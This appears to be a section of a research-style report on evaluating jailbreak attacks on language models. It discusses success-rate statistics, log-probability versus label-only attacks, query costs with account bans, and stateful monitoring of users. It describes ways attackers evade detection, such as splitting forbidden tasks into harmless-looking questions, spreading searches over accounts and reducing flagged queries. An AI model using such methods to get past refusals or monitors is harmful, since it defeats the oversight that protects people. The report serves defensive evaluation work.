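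Success on 50 out of 50 requests does not prove that the attack always works. If the requests were a random sample from a larger set, the true success rate could be as low as 94%, by the same reasoning as for a run of refusals. Some of the figures for earlier attacks came from different requests and judges, so comparisons with them also need care. One earlier method reached 92% on Llama 2 7B with ten restarts, but 46% with one.

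### Giving the baseline the same knowledge

A new attack can look like an advance simply because it has information that the older method lacked. Suya and colleagues showed this for attacks on image classifiers. ODS-RGF, which used four surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average, about half as many as Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates, and ran the query-based search only on those that did not also fool the target. Square Attack then needed only 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, compared with 97.7% of the time for ODS-RGF.

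An attack with a high level of access may still use it poorly. Suya and colleagues' top-k attack, which was given only the top class's score in this test, clearly beat the best earlier top-k attack but mostly did worse than a label-only one. An attacker who sees the score can always run the label-only attack, so the result reflects a weakness in the methods. The scores should be valuable, since with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used every score succeeded almost always. A low ASR from a top-k attack is therefore weak evidence that top-k scores are safe to release.

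The ranking of attacks can depend even on the unit used to measure their budget. Researchers often give image attacks the same number of optimization steps, but some attacks take much longer per step. In one of Suya and colleagues' comparisons, an attack called MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind another, SMI-FGSM, after equal numbers of steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and came out ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Given enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates level off and comparing them at equal running time or cost.

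These experiments used image classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to language models. But the same kinds of unequal comparison occur in tests of language models, such as the comparison of 392 responses against one.

### Before comparing two success rates

The table lists what a reader needs to know about both tests.

| Part of the test | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Target | The exact model version, its system prompt and temperature, and any filters around it |
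| Requests | How many there were, whether answering them would really be harmful, and whether both tests used the same ones |
| Judge | What it counts as a success, and how often people agree with it on this target and this attack |
| Budget | Responses and restarts per request, whether the best response counts, running time, and any help from other models or from people |
| Access | What the interface returned, what the attack used, and whether the attacker could write the system prompt or the start of the response |

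It also helps to know how often the plain requests succeeded with the same number of attempts. If the judge also guided the attack, the attack may have selected inputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses, so a separate judge should grade the final responses.

Chance can shift an ASR considerably when the test set is small. With 50 requests, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If two attacks used the same requests, it is better to compare them request by request, because this removes differences in how hard the requests were. ASR also varies with attack settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single ASR is incomplete unless researchers also report how the rate varies across versions of the same attack.

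Many papers leave some of these facts out. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation. Readers usually can't correct for a different number of attempts or a different judge unless the researchers kept a record of every attempt. With that record, anyone can recalculate the rate for one attempt or fifty and have another judge grade the same responses.

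## Query costs, detection and the realism of the assumptions

A jailbreak test can look for the worst a capable attacker could do with every plausible advantage. It can also forecast what actual attackers will do with the skill, money and patience they have. People who disagree about whether a test should give the attacker log-probabilities often have different purposes in mind.

### Worst cases and forecasts

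| | Worst-case test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could anyone get past the refusals? | How often will attackers get past them, and how? |
| Attacker's knowledge | Anything an attacker could plausibly obtain | What attackers probably have |
| Budget | Large | Limited by fees, working time, skill and account bans |
| Main evidence | The strongest attack that testers can find | Incident records, providers' logs and decoy systems |

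Let V be the highest success rate that any attack could reach with a given kind of access and a given number of queries. Attackers can ignore information they don't need, so extra access can't lower V:

V(labels) ≤ V(log-probabilities) ≤ V(weights)

A test measures one attack, whose true success rate can't exceed V. If an attack that uses log-probabilities succeeds on 90% of requests, V is at least 90% for attackers with log-probabilities or weights, but it could be far lower for attackers who see only labels. If an attack that uses only labels succeeds on 90%, V is at least 90% for all three kinds of attacker. A failed attack sets no upper limit on V, because a better attack may exist. Nasr and colleagues make the same point when they write that a test can't prove a defence robust. At most, it can show that a determined attempt to break the defence failed.

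A forecast also depends on how many attackers use each method. Suppose 99% of attackers use hand-written prompts that work 5% of the time, and 1% run a log-probability search that works 90% of the time. The worst-case success rate is 90%, but only about 6% of all attackers succeed. Hiding the log-probabilities would barely change the overall rate, though it could still matter a great deal if the 1% have the most dangerous aims.

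### The argument that these attacks are unrealistic

The case against counting attacks that need log-probabilities has four premises:

1. The attack works only if the attacker can read token probabilities from the target.
2. Deployed systems hide those probabilities.
3. Attackers can't get them, or anything nearly as useful, in another way.
4. A test should include only attacks that someone could carry out on the deployed system.

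If all four are true, the attack's success rate has little bearing on the safety of the deployed system.

Providers increasingly hide the probabilities, although some interfaces have leaked them and some current models still return them in certain settings. The claim that attackers can't get anything nearly as useful is harder to defend, but the available substitutes don't refute it. Attack inputs found on a proxy model often fail on the target, and an attacker who wants a surrogate classifier has to train it on the target's own decisions. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this means sending inputs that the target will flag. Zhang, Xi and colleagues used 120,000 queries per target to train surrogates that rank jailbreaks.

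Label-only attacks are a more serious problem for the argument, because they need neither probabilities nor a surrogate classifier. In a 2026 result, UK AISI testers got past two deployed guard classifiers using only flag-or-no-flag feedback. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries, although the testers used accounts exempt from banning for the GPT-5 work.

Attackers can also work with approximate feedback. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) studies attackers who try to extract an application's hidden instructions but can't check whether a response reproduces them correctly. One simulated attacker uses a second language model to guess from the response whether the instructions have leaked. Another practises on instructions from other applications.

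If the target's weights are public, attackers can compute its probabilities themselves. But they may not need a jailbreak, because they can remove the guardrails altogether, as Davies notes in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-team work. Log-probability attacks on open models are therefore useful mainly as evidence about hosted systems built on the same or similar models.

Requiring that someone could carry out the attack on the deployed system makes sense for a forecast but is too strict for a worst-case test. An attacker may need log-probabilities to find a jailbreak but not to use it. If a search on a more open version of the system finds an input that works, anyone who later obtains that input can paste it into a chat window.

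The argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should assume a success rate obtained with log-probabilities will hold for a service that hides them. It doesn't show that such a service's refusals are hard to get past.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no attacks that used gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake).

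They then examined data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

This is only weak evidence about jailbreaks, because it comes from an earlier period and other kinds of systems, and because an incident database can include only what people notice and report. The slides end with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". A later paper on detecting network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeats that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients to avoid detection.

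However, attackers can run an automated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes instead and keep the best. Many log-probability jailbreaks also work this way, so attackers who don't use gradients may still be running automated searches.

Research on language models also seems to differ from what skilled attackers do. *SoK* lists log-probability attacks among the three dominant kinds of jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role-play and adversarial suffixes. Applying any of them to a new request took only a template and, for the ciphers, an encoding step. But the researchers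 chose the 28 for breadth, so the counts don't show how common each method is. A template also doesn't show how someone found the jailbreak.

In some documented cases of misuse, people avoided triggering refusals instead of trying to bypass them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about things like the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Fraudulent job applicants likewise asked language models for help with cover letters and interview questions, requests that look harmless on their own.

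These cases became known because someone was caught or investigated, so they may not be typical. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a more direct way to collect evidence, which is to run a network of decoy AI agents and watch how attackers probe them. Decoys probably attract opportunists more than attackers with a particular target in mind, but they could show whether attackers run long searches at all.

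### The argument for a fully informed attacker

The opposing argument starts from the defender's uncertainty:

1. Defenders can't be sure what attackers know, and secrets tend to get out.
2. Attackers can study a defence after its release and adapt to it.
3. A defence that withstands the best-informed attacker will withstand everyone who knows less.
4. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker is fully informed.

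Nasr and colleagues take this view and also give their attacker ample computing power. They cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware can break in a day isn't secure, even if the attack needs that much computation.

"The Attacker Moves Second" provides strong evidence that attackers who adapt do much better than a fixed list of attacks. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. Most of the defences were against prompt injection, but the attacks also succeeded 96–100% of the time against two jailbreak defences.

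MELON, a defence against prompt injection, detects attacks by running the model a second time with a different instruction. In one experiment, an automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time when given no information about the defence and 95% of the time when given full information. Keeping the design secret therefore reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points but still left it high.

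However, an attacker can know everything about a defence's design and still be unable to read a log-probability that the interface doesn't return. Kerckhoffs allowed the defender to keep a key secret, and the closest equivalent in a hosted language model is its weights. The comparison is imperfect because a provider can't cheaply replace the weights if they leak.

Testers can therefore set the two assumptions separately. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker who has a description of the defence, sees which actions it blocked and gets 200 evaluations per case, but can't see the model's internal states. Yin and colleagues give their attacker only the system's final outcome. When Nasr and colleagues attacked guard classifiers, they gave their search the classifier's confidence score as well as its decision. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the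 four guards and 71% against the fourth. Those results don't show how well it would have done with the decision alone.

The claim that a defence will withstand less-informed attackers is true only if it withstands the best possible attack, which a test may not include. In a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online contest, who had only limited information and feedback, collectively succeeded in every case. Giving an automated attacker more data doesn't guarantee a stronger test.

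Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common than fully informed ones. Nasr and colleagues accept this for guard classifiers, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Later work makes the purpose of the fully informed test clearer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test of systems that check an AI agent's actions against fixed rules, using an attacker who knows those rules. It states in advance how to interpret each outcome. If attackers almost never succeed, even with a strong, optimized attack, that is evidence the new defences are better than earlier ones. If the defences fail, their previously reported success rates weren't measuring security. The protocol also measures how much useful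 work the system can still do, since a system that blocks everything would pass any security test.

### Why money is a poor measure of cost

API fees for a jailbreak search can be low. PAL, the attack that used log-probabilities and a proxy model, cost $1.54 per success. But such a search may still be impractical if the provider records refused queries and closes the account after ten of them.

Debenedetti and colleagues give a formula that includes this cost:

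cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of sending any query. Q_flagged is the number the system flags as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query, such as the risk of losing the account. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

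One study of six label-only attacks on image classifiers found that between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. The researchers then designed attacks that send more queries in total but fewer flagged ones, and tried one on a commercial filter for sexual images.

| | Standard attack | Stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed at seven flags each | 25 | 12 |

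The stealthier attack used 38% more queries in total but would need about half as many accounts. The account figures are estimates based on Meta's policy of restricting an account for a day after seven violations, and the filter used in the test didn't penalize flagged queries. An attacker willing to wait out the restriction might need fewer accounts.

Reducing flagged queries doesn't always save an attacker money. Another of their attacks cut flagged queries by about a third but sent roughly 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. By the formula, this saves money only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one, which is within their estimated range but far from certain. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that they overlooked the cost of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024)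 objects instead that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

The share of flagged queries could be even higher in a jailbreak search, because a well-defended target refuses nearly every candidate until late in the search. But a provider might flag only the queries its guard classifier blocks, and not those the language model itself refuses. A search against the model alone would then attract less attention.

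*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives competing attacks the same number of queries, partly to reflect the risk of detection. But two attacks that use the same number of queries can differ greatly in how many the provider flags, as the image attacks show. A test report should therefore give both the total number of queries and the number flagged.

Fees also leave out human work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. They also describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

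Davies measures the effort of an attack in expert time. UK AISI's team used a public attack to jailbreak one model in about 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls this a rough measure, but it includes skilled work, which API fees do not.

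Dollar costs can still be useful for comparing models tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, and the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak that worked across many requests for less than an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure alone doesn't show how many of the attacker's queries a provider would have flagged.

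### Monitoring across many queries

An attacker gets a new chance with every query if a filter judges each one separately, but if the provider also counts refusals, each refusal brings the attacker closer to losing the account. Suppose a provider closes an account at its seventh refusal, and an attacker keeps sending the same input. The table gives the chance that an account gets at least one acceptance before it closes, and the number of accounts needed for a 50% chance of success.

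| Acceptance probability | Chance of success with one account | Accounts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 1 |
| 1% | 6.8% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | about 990 |

Without monitoring, an attacker could get an even chance of success with the 0.01% input by sending about 7,000 cheap queries. Monitoring would force the attacker to use almost a thousand accounts, and opening that many may attract attention. This rule would also catch some innocent users, such as novelists or security researchers whose questions the model often refuses.

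A provider can look for signs of an attacker's search as well as count refusals. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing queries to an image classifier and looking for sequences that seem to be steps in building an attack. Attackers usually try many small variations on one input, so the defender compares each new query with the stored ones and, if it is too similar, rejects it or bans the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

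That success hasn't extended to attackers who adapt. Chen and colleagues themselves introduced attacks that evade this kind of detection, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that later versions remain vulnerable. Some of these defences compare queries only within one account, so an attacker can spread a search over several, though others compare queries across all accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity checks can also flag harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera. Similar checks could flag a developer who tests small changes to a prompt.

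Brown and colleagues tested monitoring on language models with an attacker that splits a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless, sends those to a strong model, and uses a weaker open model to combine the answers. On 50 biology questions that strong models usually refuse, this approach got the right answer 50.6% of the time with GPT-5 as the strong model, compared with 1.3% for asking directly and 18.7% for the best of four jailbreak methods. Counting refusals would be a poor defence here because the attacker tries to avoid them.

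Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and asks a language model whether together they suggest misuse. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for classifying single queries to 0.86 for classifying users. The monitor became less reliable when the attacker's history also contained many harmless queries. The researchers simulated the users and assumed that the provider could link all of a person's queries to one identity.

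Monitoring can also make the attacker's feedback less useful. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which early layers block attacks at scale. The final outcome depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so an attacker who loses an account hours later can't easily tell which message caused the loss. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also note that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger systems.

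Even a few attempts can stand out. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested attackers who had at most eight attempts per case and saw only the verdict of a language model that sorts security alerts. It calls such probing noisy and suggests that defenders treat the noise as a further warning sign.

### Does withholding log-probabilities protect refusals?

| Method of attack | Effect of withholding log-probabilities |
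|---|---|
| Search guided by the target's log-probabilities | Stops it in its original form, and makes a replacement that uses sampling much more expensive |
| Search guided by text or labels | None |
| Repeating a plain request | None |
| Using a jailbreak that someone has already found | None |
| Transfer from an open model | None, unless the attacker also uses the target's log-probabilities |
| Attack on a separate guard classifier | Little, because the log-probabilities come from the language model |

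Withholding log-probabilities hides how close a refused input came to working, but it doesn't change the chance that the model will accept the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a related mistake in research on image classifiers, where defences seemed strong because ordinary gradient attacks couldn't find a useful signal. Using new methods, the researchers got around seven of the nine defences they studied. The parallel isn't exact, because they could inspect the models, whereas an API customer can't always recover what the provider withholds.

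Withholding token scores protects a model more when the provider also monitors refusals. By Kaneko and Baldwin's rough figures, an attacker needs 100 queries with token scores and 1,000 with only text. If every query counted as a violation and the provider closed each account after seven violations, the attacker would need 15 accounts with token scores and 143 without them. Without monitoring, the extra 900 queries might add a few dollars in fees.

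The provider has to weigh this against the loss to developers who use log-probabilities to measure confidence and to outside safety testers. The provider could compromise by withholding log-probabilities only when a guard classifier flags the request. A developer sorting news headlines would rarely notice, but an attacker could still read the probabilities for harmful requests that the classifier misses.

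On present evidence, withholding log-probabilities offers modest protection against one kind of search and is a poor reason to consider a model's refusals secure. Testers could measure its value directly by attacking one model with and without log-probabilities, using the strongest available attack for each kind of access and recording flagged queries, accounts used and working hours. If attackers without log-probabilities eventually reached the same success rate, withholding would only have increased the effort required. If their success rate levelled off lower, withholding might have prevented them from finding some successful inputs, although the testers would first have to rule out a weak attack as the cause.

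Providers may already have some of the evidence needed to forecast the effect of withholding log-probabilities. They could check their logs for how many of the accounts they closed for jailbreak searches had ever requested log-probabilities. They could also compare traffic before and after they withdrew the option from a model. If few of the closed accounts had used the option, withholding it would have little effect on the attackers that providers currently catch, although more careful attackers might not appear in the logs at all.
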